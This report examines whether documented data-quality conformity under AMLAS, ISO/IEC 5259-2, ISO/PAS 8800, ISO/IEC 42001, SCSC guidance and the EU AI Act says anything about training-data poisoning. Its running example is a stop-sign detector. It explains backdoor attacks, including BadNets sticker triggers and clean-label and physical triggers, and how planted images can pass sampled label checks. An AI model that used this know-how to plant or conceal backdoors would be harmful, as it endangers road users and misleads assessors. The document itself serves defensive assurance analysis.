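# Data-quality conformity as evidence against training-data poisoning in safety cases

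## What are a safety case, a data-quality check and a poisoned dataset?

In machine learning, developers build software by collecting data instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs fit those data. When a model does safety-related work, such as finding road signs for a self-driving car, its developers have to persuade other people that it is acceptably safe, and much of what they present concerns the data. Laws, standards and engineering methods contain data-quality clauses, which require the data to be, for example, accurate, complete, representative or balanced.

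Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. Quality clauses and poisoning are easy to confuse because they concern the same dataset. If a developer documents that the training data meet the quality clauses, what has the developer shown about planted data?

### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. (Engineers say "assurance case" when the claim is not only about safety.) *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them, and people tend to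 neglect the reasoning. For example, if the claim is "the detector finds stop signs in fog" and the evidence is a test report, the reasoning has to explain why a test on those particular images, from that particular camera, is enough to believe the claim.

Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems. Their worked example, which this report also uses, is a detector that picks out road signs in the frames of a car's video camera. The detector is an illustration, not a fielded product. One requirement they derive from an analysis of the vehicle is that the detector must correctly find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The safety case has to support the claim that the trained model meets this requirement.

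Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws such an argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN diagrams mainly use six kinds of element. The examples in the table follow the AMLAS argument patterns, applied to the sign detector.

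| Element | What it holds | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The training data meet the accuracy requirements |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over each type of data requirement |
| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | Results of the label-accuracy check |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | Description of the roads and weather in which the car will drive |
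| Assumption | A statement that the author leaves without support on purpose | The system safety process has identified the safety requirements that fall to the detector |
| Justification | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Why these types of data requirement are enough |

Arrows join the elements. An author who draws an arrow from a goal to a solution is claiming that this evidence is sufficient to establish the truth of that goal, but SCSC states that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to its own element. An author can mark a goal with a hollow diamond to show that the argument beneath it is still missing. The standard also has extensions for recording doubt, including confidence arguments (separate arguments for trusting the evidence)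 and ways to draw defeaters (stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong).

### Learning from labelled examples, and checking the examples

The sign detector learns by supervised learning. Its developers assemble a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is a label that a person has attached to it. The label consists of a box drawn around the sign and the sign's name. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* links images to correct labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters to find a function *h* that approximates *f*. The adjustments reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The developers hope that *h* will generalise, meaning that it will also work on images outside the training set.

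A road-sign classifier learns that a red octagon means stop from pairs of images and labels, not from a written rule. A wrong pair is therefore roughly equivalent to a wrong line in a specification, and the training procedure fits the model to it along with the rest. The pair does not record whether its label came from a careful, tired or hostile annotator.

A data-quality check compares the dataset with a stated requirement. Paterson and colleagues set five such requirements for the detector, covering relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Accuracy needs checking because people draw the boxes largely by hand and make mistakes. In the worked example, the developers train their annotators and then check the boxes in a random sample of the labelled images. In a stricter version, a second person labels the sample again without seeing the original labels, and the data pass if the number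 of disagreements stays under an agreed limit. Other checks count what the dataset contains. When the developers in the example tabulate the weather in their images, they find too few with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

Conformity is the finding that a stated requirement holds. The developer may make that finding from its own checks, or an auditor may make it by reviewing the developer's records. For some products in the European Union, the finding must come from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. These assessors do not necessarily examine the data differently. An auditor might relabel a fresh sample of images or only read the developer's account of doing so, and could find conformity either way.

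### Accidental defects and planted ones

Accidental defects are errors in the data that nobody intended. For example, an annotator may cut off the edge of a sign when drawing the box, or the team may forget to film at night. These defects can be serious, but they aren't designed to get past the developer's checks, so an annotator's mistakes are no rarer in the images the developer samples than in the rest.

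*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between accident and fraud with a supplier whose promotional emails keep landing in a customer's spam folder. This might be chance, or a competitor might have flooded the customer with spam containing the supplier's name until the learning filter associated the name with spam. The symptom is the same in both cases, but a competitor who caused it deliberately can try again.

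NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It also classifies attackers by what they know. At one end are "white-box" attackers, who have full knowledge of the system. NIST includes among them the adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and plans around them. NIST concedes that full knowledge is a strong assumption, which analysts make to test a system against the worst case. For data-quality checks, though, the assumption is easily met, because anyone can obtain the standards that describe a good dataset. If a labelling contractor's employee plans to do harm and knows that the developer inspects the boxes on a sample of images, the employee will draw accurate boxes to pass the inspection.

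Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Neither case involved a safety-related system, and both were easy to notice.

Kinds of poisoning differ in how noisy they make the data. An indiscriminate attack tries to make the model worse at everything, for instance by swapping the labels of dogs and parrots throughout the data. The result looks much like very bad annotation, and Cinà and colleagues note that a large share of wrong labels may arouse suspicion. A targeted attack leaves general performance intact and tries to make the model fail on a single input, for instance by mistaking one particular photograph of a dog for a parrot. A backdoor attack also leaves general performance intact, but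 it makes the model fail on any input that carries the attacker's mark.

### The sticker on the stop sign

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the running example, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training set, each labelled "speed limit". The detector still learns to recognise ordinary signs, but it also learns to read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. It does well in tests on ordinary photographs because none of them shows the sticker. Later the attacker puts a sticker on a real stop sign. NIST points out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. Here the attacker must alter both the dataset and a physical sign, but putting a sticker on a sign is fairly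 easy.

The example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), and pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the signs in some of them. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They trained a detector with each of three triggers, a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and each detector classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images, the three backdoored detectors had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered data. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

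That last test used only one sign, and the average accuracies hide larger drops in individual classes. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb as trigger, so a buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. But the buyer in the paper accepts any model that reaches a target accuracy on held-out images, and all three models looked normal on that test.

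In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who hires an outside party to train a model, and that party poisons the training data. Inspecting the dataset beforehand would not reveal the attack, because the trainer adds the poisoned images after the customer hands the data over. The attacker who matters most for a data-quality check appears in another scenario, described by Cinà and colleagues, in which the developer trains the model in-house but gathers data from outside sources that may be corrupt. The poisoned images are then in the dataset that the developer samples, counts and signs off.

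A visible yellow square on a mislabelled sign is also about the easiest poison for a person to spot. Much of the work since 2017 has gone into making poisons harder to spot, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results. Turner, Tsipras and Madry showed in 2019 how to build poisons whose labels are correct, so that an annotator who looks at the image agrees with the label. Researchers call these clean-label attacks. Liu and co-workers used natural-looking triggers such as reflections. Nguyen and Tran trained a generator that makes a different trigger for every image, and later used slight warping of the whole picture, which leaves no sticker to find. Other groups extended backdoors from image classification to object detection, which is the sign detector's own task, and some made objects disappear from the output. Physical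 triggers such as sunglasses, T-shirts and Post-it notes were highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes triggers that look like mud or traffic cones. Both are normal on a road, so no reviewer would think to remove them from a driving dataset. The researchers placed a cone at different positions along the path in four real driving scenarios and report that it reliably set off the backdoor in the lane detector. Four scenarios is a small sample, and the claim of reliability comes from the researchers who designed the attack.

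### Integrity in two senses

Safety engineers and security engineers both want training data to have integrity, but the word has two meanings. In data quality, it means that the data are intact and free of corruption, whatever the cause. For example, no files have been truncated and no labels have been lost in a conversion. In security, it means that nobody who wants to cause harm has altered or planted any of the data.

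Reference works mix the two. The *data integrity* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, a data-storage industry association, gives them separate numbered definitions, with unauthorised alteration under data security and unintended alteration under data management. NIST's *data integrity* entry mostly defines the term by unauthorised change, but one definition covers change in an "unauthorized or accidental manner", and the entry credits both wordings to the same government glossary. NIST's entry for plain "integrity" also lists "complete and unaltered", and completeness is a data-quality term. The *data integrity* entry from ATIS, a telecommunications industry body, has six definitions, one of which is an expectation of data quality.

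The word "integrity" can cause confusion when writer and reader understand it differently. A data engineer who has compared file counts and checksums writes "data integrity verified" to mean that nothing broke in transit. A reviewer who knows the security sense can read the same line as a statement about tampering. NIST's taxonomy of attacks adds a further use, in which an "integrity violation" is an attack that makes the model's predictions serve the adversary's aim. A dataset that arrived intact can therefore still be used to cause an integrity violation in NIST's sense.

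Reading "integrity" strictly in the security sense does not settle the matter either, because several published definitions are narrower than they look. Under some definitions in NIST's glossary, data have integrity as long as nobody has altered them without authority since they were created, transmitted or stored. The *Data Integrity* entry in IADC's drilling-industry lexicon quotes a 2007 industrial-security standard, with a note that the term does not deal with "the trustworthiness of the source of the values". If the contractor's employee makes the mislabeled image with the sticker before anyone computes the first checksum, every later checksum will match.

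## What do data-quality clauses ask developers to show?

The developer of the sign detector could be following several documents on data quality at once, from a university's method to international standards. To compare them, suppose that an employee of the labelling contractor has slipped a few hundred photographs of stop signs with yellow stickers into the training set, each labelled as a speed-limit sign. What does each document require the developer to show, and would the work of showing it uncover those photographs?

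### The AMLAS data argument

AMLAS gives the data their own branch of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues provide this branch as a GSN pattern, a diagram with blanks for the developer to fill in. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are "sufficient". The claim covers the development data used for training, the internal test data used to choose between candidate models, and the verification data, which the developer must keep away from the model until they think it is fit for release.

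Beneath the top claim, the developer has to argue that the data requirements are good enough, meaning that data which meet them make it possible to build a model that satisfies the safety requirements. A justification report supports this. The developer also has to argue that the actual data meet the requirements, and here the pattern branches into four claims, one for each property:

- Relevance is the extent to which the data represent the environment and the system in which the model will work.
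- Completeness is the extent to which every feature that matters in that environment, such as rain or glare, appears in the data for every class of sign.
- Accuracy concerns variation in how people gather, process and label the data. A requirement for accuracy sets limits on that variation.
- Balance means that there are enough samples of each class.

Each claim rests on its own validation results. The pattern also contains a justification node for the choice of these four.

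The four properties come from an earlier survey of the literature on data management for machine learning by members of the York group. The survey is a reasonable source for a list, but it covers what people want from data and does not analyze how data could make a car drive through a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues seem aware of this, since they include "how the data desiderata could be justified from a safety perspective" among their open questions. If the argument omits poisoning, a reviewer should be able to find that out from the justification node. A developer who writes there that AMLAS recommends these four properties has filled in the node without considering whether a fifth is missing.

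The pattern also includes a data generation log, in which the team records how it collected, processed and augmented the data and what problems came up. The log is the closest thing in the data argument to a provenance record, which shows where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. But the diagram shows the log as context, so no claim in the pattern relies on it as evidence.

### Five requirements for the stop-sign detector

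In the worked example, the four properties become five data requirements, DR1 to DR5.

| Requirement | Property | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: the images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | Relevance | The vehicle will carry a different camera, but one with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: every road sign in the images is one found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team has to look for signs that do not apply in the UK and remove them |
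| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it | Accuracy | Training for all labelling staff, and a check of the boxes in a random sample |
| DR4: there are equally many samples of each sign in the Highway Code | Balance | Metadata showed too few of some wildlife warning signs, so the team merged them into one class; it also discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
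| DR5: the samples represent each viable combination of weather, light and sign condition | Completeness | A tally of the features in each image, with synthetic images to make up a shortage of heavy rain |

Paterson and colleagues disclose the problems in their example, such as the wrong country and the wrong camera, which is the purpose of a safety case. But the sticker photographs still meet the data-quality requirements.

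The planted photographs meet DR1 if they came from a similar camera, and DR2 because stop signs exist in the UK. DR3, as written, covers only the box, so a perfectly drawn box around a stop sign meets it even if the label reads "speed limit". A careful developer would check the label too, since the general definition of accuracy covers labelling. DR4 is based on the number of images per class, and the planted photographs count as speed-limit signs. If the team discards surplus speed-limit images at random, it removes some of the planted ones, but their share of the class stays about the same.

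DR5 might even give the team a reason to include the photographs. The example sets four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations before the team removes the impossible ones. To cover the rest, the team needs pictures of signs that are slightly damaged or partly hidden, and a stop sign with a sticker on it looks like one of those.

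The clean-up for DR2 is probably the best chance to catch the photographs, if somebody finds the German signs by looking through the images rather than filtering by label.

At one point Paterson and colleagues ask for "an adversarial mindset", meaning that the verification data should include extreme weather and combinations that trouble human drivers, such as fog together with partly hidden signs in low light. This is good advice, but it addresses difficult driving conditions rather than deliberate attacks. Their example then tests how much fog the detector tolerates before it misses its performance target, and a backdoored detector that reads ordinary signs well could pass that test.

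### ISO/IEC 5259-2 and the arithmetic of quality

AMLAS leaves developers to decide how to measure each property. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) provide a more detailed vocabulary in their joint standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), which engineers cite as ISO/IEC 5259-2.

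The standard distinguishes between data-quality characteristics, requirements and measures. A characteristic is a category, such as accuracy. A requirement describes a property that the data must have for a given use and includes acceptance criteria, which can be numerical or qualitative. A measure is a variable whose value comes from measuring a characteristic. To get that value, the developer quantifies one or more elements and combines them using a calculation that the standard calls a measurement function, then compares the result with the criteria.

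Three simple ratios give the flavour. They illustrate the approach and are not the standard's own formulas.

- For label accuracy, divide the number of sampled boxes on which a second annotator agrees by the number sampled. With 490 agreements in a sample of 500, the result is 490/500 = 0.98.
- For balance, divide the size of the smallest class by the size of the largest. With 900 and 1,000 images, the result is 0.9.
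- For completeness, divide the number of feature combinations that appear in the data by the number that should. If 1,200 out of 1,500 viable combinations appear, the result is 0.8.

All three are counts of items, sorted by some visible property. If the acceptance criterion for label accuracy is 0.97, the data in the first example pass with ten disagreements in the sample. They pass whether ten people each made one accidental mistake or one person mislabeled all ten items on purpose, because the ratio is the same.

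The contents list of ISO/IEC 5259-2 has 23 characteristics in four groups:

- Inherent characteristics, which belong to the data themselves: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness.
- Characteristics that depend on both the data and the system that holds them: accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability and understandability.
- System-dependent characteristics: availability, portability and recoverability.
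- Additional characteristics: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness.

None of the 23 characteristics is named for tampering, and neither "integrity" nor "security" is on the list. Credibility, traceability and auditability come closest, because they could lead a developer to ask where the data came from and could help an investigator afterwards. But an image can be fully traceable to the contractor who supplied it and still be poisoned.

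The first three groups come from an older standard for data in general, ISO/IEC 25012 of 2008. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists that standard's 15 characteristics, and 14 of them reappear in ISO/IEC 5259-2. The missing one is confidentiality, the only one of the 15 that is plainly about keeping unauthorised people away. Its omission makes little difference here, because confidentiality concerns who can read the data, and the contractor's employee has permission to read them.

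The introduction to the standard gives "incomplete, false or outdated data" as examples of quality problems and does not mention poisoning. The word "false" could include a deliberately falsified label, but beside "incomplete" and "outdated" it reads more like a description of the result than of a motive. ISO/IEC also write in the introduction that a standardised approach to delivering high-quality data is "necessary" for models to be safe and reliable, which leaves room for other requirements.

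The phrase "conforms to ISO/IEC 5259-2" in a safety case means little without a list of the data-quality characteristics and measures the developer chose. Each organisation chooses these to suit its use of the data, so two developers with the same images could measure different things and each report that the data meet the requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same principle in ISO 8000, another series on which ISO/IEC 5259-2 builds. ISO 8000 defines quality as conformance to stated requirements, so one dataset can conform to one requirement and fail another.

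The developer also chooses when to measure. The data being measured, which ISO/IEC call the target data, can be raw or processed, and can be for training, testing, validation or live use. A good score for the raw video frames does not cover the labels that the contractor added a month later. A data-quality report should set out the requirements, the chosen characteristics, the measures, the results and an assessment of whether the data meet the requirements. A reviewer can learn from it what the developer measured and at which stage, but none of these items requires the developer to assess who could have altered the data.

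### Road vehicles and the word "integrity"

Since the running example is a car, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024 and marked for revision in February 2026. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that performs poorly in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 also helps engineers build an assurance argument for a vehicle's AI parts, so its terms are likely to appear in safety cases almost word for word.

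*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip-maker Qualcomm applies the specification's guidance to data. It lists nine dataset properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Engineers go through the list, ask what each property requires for their system, and write dataset requirements accordingly.

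Two of the nine properties cover less than their names suggest. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets, as it does when neighbouring frames of the same video end up in both the training data and the test data. It does not refer to independent inspectors. Integrity has the two meanings described in the previous section, so a developer who documents it under ISO/PAS 8800 may be claiming either that the data was not accidentally corrupted or that nobody tampered with it.

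The scope suggests the first meaning. ISO applies the specification to unsafe behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". Attackers are not in that list, and the table of related publications in the introduction contains no cybersecurity standard. But the scope describes what goes wrong in the vehicle, not why. If a backdoor makes a detector read every stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, the detector makes the same error every time, so an engineer could reasonably class the backdoor as a systematic error. Neither the scope nor the word "integrity" alone settles which meaning applies, so an author who uses the word in a safety case under this specification should quote the definition the claim relies on.

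Abbaspour and colleagues mostly use "integrity" to mean data quality. They describe dataset verification as a check of "data integrity, consistency, and compliance with standards" with automated tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation, which looks for anomalies in a dataset's format and statistics. Such a tool can find a missing field or a class that has suddenly grown, but it wasn't built to recognise a poisoning trigger such as a sticker. They also describe a separate automated check that compares labels with what image models find in the picture. This check is more likely to catch poisoning, because an image model could notice that a stop sign has a speed-limit label. It would not help with clean-label poisons, where the label is correct.

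Much of the work under ISO/PAS 8800 goes into dataset safety analysis, in which engineers look for ways that the data could lead to harm. They do this analysis when they write the dataset requirements, when they design the dataset, and when they build it. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods, including hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and fault tree analysis. In a HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset to identify possible faults, such as missing night-time pedestrians or wrong labels. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes in the data.

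The examples given for these methods are missing scenes, labelling errors and shifts in the data. A team could also consider an attacker, for instance by adding a HAZOP entry for labels that are deliberately wrong only on signs with a sticker. Whether the table includes such an entry depends on whether a participant thinks of it, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that HAZOP relies heavily on participants' judgement.

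They also describe how driving datasets keep growing. When a car in service misreads something, the company sends the images back for relabelling, retrains the model and deploys it again. Each round adds new images and labels, so an earlier finding that the dataset met its requirements does not cover the data added since. The specification includes a maintenance stage for this, in which the developer keeps monitoring and revising the data.

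### A management standard and a European draft

Unlike the other documents, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. Certifiers audit the organisation rather than a particular dataset. The data controls in Annex A cover management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. The control on quality requires the organisation to define its data-quality requirements and ensure that the data meet them. The control on provenance requires a documented process for recording where data came from.

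Provenance is more relevant to the sticker photographs than anything in DR1 to DR5, because a good record would show which contractor supplied them, and perhaps which employee. But the controls largely leave the organisation to decide what the process involves. A certificate shows that an auditor found a process in place, but not that anybody used the records to look for planted images.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers who conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The draft carries no such presumption, so a safety case can use it as guidance at most.

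### The Data Safety Guidance

The foreword to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, February 2026) warns that even specially curated machine-learning data can suffer from "bias, poisoning and omission". The guidance covers all kinds of data in safety-related systems, from railway signal layouts to training images. A working group of the club has revised it almost every year since 2015.

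The guidance lists 24 data properties, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, traceability and timeliness. Engineers use the list to ask what would happen if the data lost each property. Integrity means that the data are "correct, true and unaltered". "History" means that the data have an audit trail of changes, and "Goldilocks" means that there is neither too much data nor too little.

That definition is broader than most of those in the previous section, and it handles the case of the contractor's employee better. The mislabelled image may be unaltered, but it fails the definition because it is not true. However, it is difficult to show that data are true. A checksum can only show that data are unaltered, so a developer who offers one as evidence of integrity under this definition has supported only a third of the claim.

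The guidance also contains objectives, each with a document that the developer should produce. Objective 4.f reads, "Unintended behaviour resulting from malicious data SHALL be identified and analysed", and the evidence for it goes into an "unintended behaviours report". The guidance requires developers who claim conformance to provide evidence for every item marked SHALL, so a developer who has checked only accuracy, completeness and balance cannot honestly claim to conform.

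The working group places the requirement to verify that data meet their safety requirements under Principle 3. It places malicious data under Principle 4, which deals with hazardous behaviour that arises from the way a system uses its data. A developer who has verified the data against their safety requirements therefore still has to analyse what malicious data could do. Another objective requires the developer to document residual risks, which would typically go into the safety case.

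There are limits to how far a safety case can rely on this. Objective 4.f is one line in a table, and it calls for analysis without setting a test that the data must pass. A more general objective, 4.b, requires the developer to both analyse and address unintended behaviour resulting from data, which presumably includes hostile data. The guidance is voluntary, and a standard's specific objectives for data take precedence over it unless the parties agree otherwise. A claim of conformance to an earlier edition does not carry over to the current one, because the working group has since made some optional material mandatory.

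A footnote on the Goldilocks property describes a failure that involved no attacker but still bears on the sticker photographs. Several safety-critical systems shared a data bus, and the receivers used parity and cyclic redundancy checks, which catch messages garbled in transit. The designers had intended these checks for occasional errors. Then a transceiver broke and filled the bus with so much random noise that several messages a second passed the checks by chance, with potentially lethal results. The checks worked as designed, but the errors no longer came from the source the designers had assumed.

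### The documents compared

| Document | Properties or controls | Deliberate tampering |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, from Paterson and colleagues | Relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance | No claim about it in the data argument; the justification node is the natural place to raise it |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | 23 characteristics, from which the organisation chooses | No characteristic named for it; the introduction mentions "false" data but not poisoning |
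| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nine properties, including integrity and traceability | Not named in the scope; "integrity" needs its definition quoted beside it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on data management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation | No data control named for it; provenance records could help to trace it |
| *Data Safety Guidance*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club | 24 properties, including integrity, traceability and history | Poisoning named in the foreword; analysis of malicious data mandatory for conformance |

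## Which clauses deal with poisoning?

Few of the documents in the previous section mention deliberate tampering. EU law and the rules of several industries cover it, but usually in a cybersecurity clause that requires separate evidence. A developer can therefore complete a data-quality file without addressing poisoning.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places its most demanding product requirements on high-risk systems, which include many safety components. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

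Article 10, on data governance, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also manage the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and any biases or gaps. Article 10 does not mention attacks on the data.

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 requires a system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that the paragraph then names five kinds of attack, including poisoning of the training set. The others are poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The provider must take measures, where appropriate,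 to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. "Where appropriate" leaves some discretion, but a provider who decides that no measure against poisoning is appropriate still needs a reason.

Article 10 already covers the sticker photographs, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an error whoever made it, but this doesn't help much. If 300 of 100,000 labels are false, the error rate is 0.3%, and a provider could reasonably answer that large datasets rarely get much cleaner. Clean-label poisons contain no wrong labels at all. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial factors that can change a model's outputs, and either kind can act on the model, its inputs or its training data. Accidental and deliberate mislabelling both act on the training data, but Article 15(5) is about the deliberate kind.

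In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act. The quality criteria in Article 10 now refer to a new Article 4a, which contains security controls, including strict limits on who has access to the data. But these controls apply when a provider processes sensitive personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias, and they protect the people in the dataset from exposure. They would not stop somebody with legitimate access from adding a false label.

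### A file that contains only the quality evidence

Articles 10 and 15 both belong to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 11 requires the technical documentation to demonstrate that the system complies with that section. A file that reports thoroughly on accuracy, balance and completeness without addressing poisoning may satisfy Article 10, but it leaves part of Article 15 unsupported.

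Small and medium-sized companies may supply the documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. How much a small developer has to write about poisoning may depend on what that form requires.

The gap can also affect who assesses the product. Some EU product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards developed at the Commission's request. For products that contain high-risk AI, the EU now allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own common specifications, that cover all the requirements in Section 2. A manufacturer who has followed a standard on dataset quality but nothing on cybersecurity cannot skip outside assessment this way.

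### What the presumptions in Article 42 cover

A presumption of conformity is a legal rule that treats meeting a named condition as meeting a requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. Article 42 contains two, and the Omnibus added a third provision with stronger wording. The table lists them alongside the general rule on harmonised standards in Article 40.

| Provision | What the provider needs | What follows in law | Bearing on the sticker photographs |
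|---|---|---|---|
| Article 42(1) | Training and testing data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of the intended use | Presumed to meet the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) | None |
| Article 42(2) | A certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal | Presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, so far as the certificate or statement covers them | Some, if the certificate covers attacks on training data |
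| Article 42(3), new in 2026 | A product that fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act | "Deemed" to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 | Depends on what the product's declaration of conformity covers |
| Article 40 | Conformity with a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers | Depends on the standard |

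Article 42(1) is the easiest clause to read too much into. Article 10(4) requires datasets to take account of the particular setting where the system will be used. If a developer trains and tests a detector on photographs from British roads and sells it for use there, the law presumes under Article 42(1) that the data meet this requirement. The employee's photographs also show British roads, so they help to establish the presumption. The presumption doesn't cover the rest of Article 10, such as freedom from errors, or anything in Article 15.

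The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42* page, on the Commission's website, begins with a summary that requires data "relevant to their intended use". The legal text below it is narrower, because the data must reflect the specific setting. The AI Act Service Desk warns that its summaries are not legally binding, but a busy safety engineer who reads only the summary could miss the narrower condition.

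The cybersecurity certificate in Article 42(2) is more relevant to poisoning, but it counts only for what it covers. If a supplier has a certificate for the computer on which the detector runs, it might show that outsiders can't easily replace the software. It would not be evidence about images that the contractor labelled a year earlier. A reviewer has to read the certificate's scope to know what it covers.

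The same limit probably applies to Article 42(3), but the new paragraph omits it, so a provider who reads only that paragraph could mistake it for a blanket exemption. Under Recital 19, which explains the paragraph, the product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 in so far as its EU declaration of conformity covers them, and the amendment should not affect how the two laws interact. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes cars, medical devices and certified aviation products, so this route matters mainly for other equipment.

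### Which systems, and from when

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Union gave late standards as one reason for the delay. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

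The car in the running example is mostly outside the Act. Vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B. The European Union expects the laws in Section B to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B and obliged the Commission to write the Act's requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain in Section A, so the Act applies to them directly. A version of the detector sold as a safety component for managing road traffic would probably come under Annex III.

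For products in Section A, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including Articles 10 and 15, where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Until then, a medical device maker can't be sure whether its duty on poisoning will come from the AI Act or from medical device law.

### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards for the two articles. Their draft prEN 18284 covers dataset quality, and prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5). The latter, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), states in its opening principles that it "does not replace non-cybersecurity requirements such as those related to data governance". A provider who conforms to the finished standard will still have to show data quality separately.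 Conforming to a standard written for Article 10 can't replace conforming to prEN 18282 either, because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers.

The draft defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker manipulates the model's training data and so affects the system's behaviour. The definition also covers poisoning of data that the system uses or retrieves in operation, so it is wider than NIST's. The draft uses a separate term, model poisoning, for manipulation of things like the model's parameters, training process or pre-trained components.

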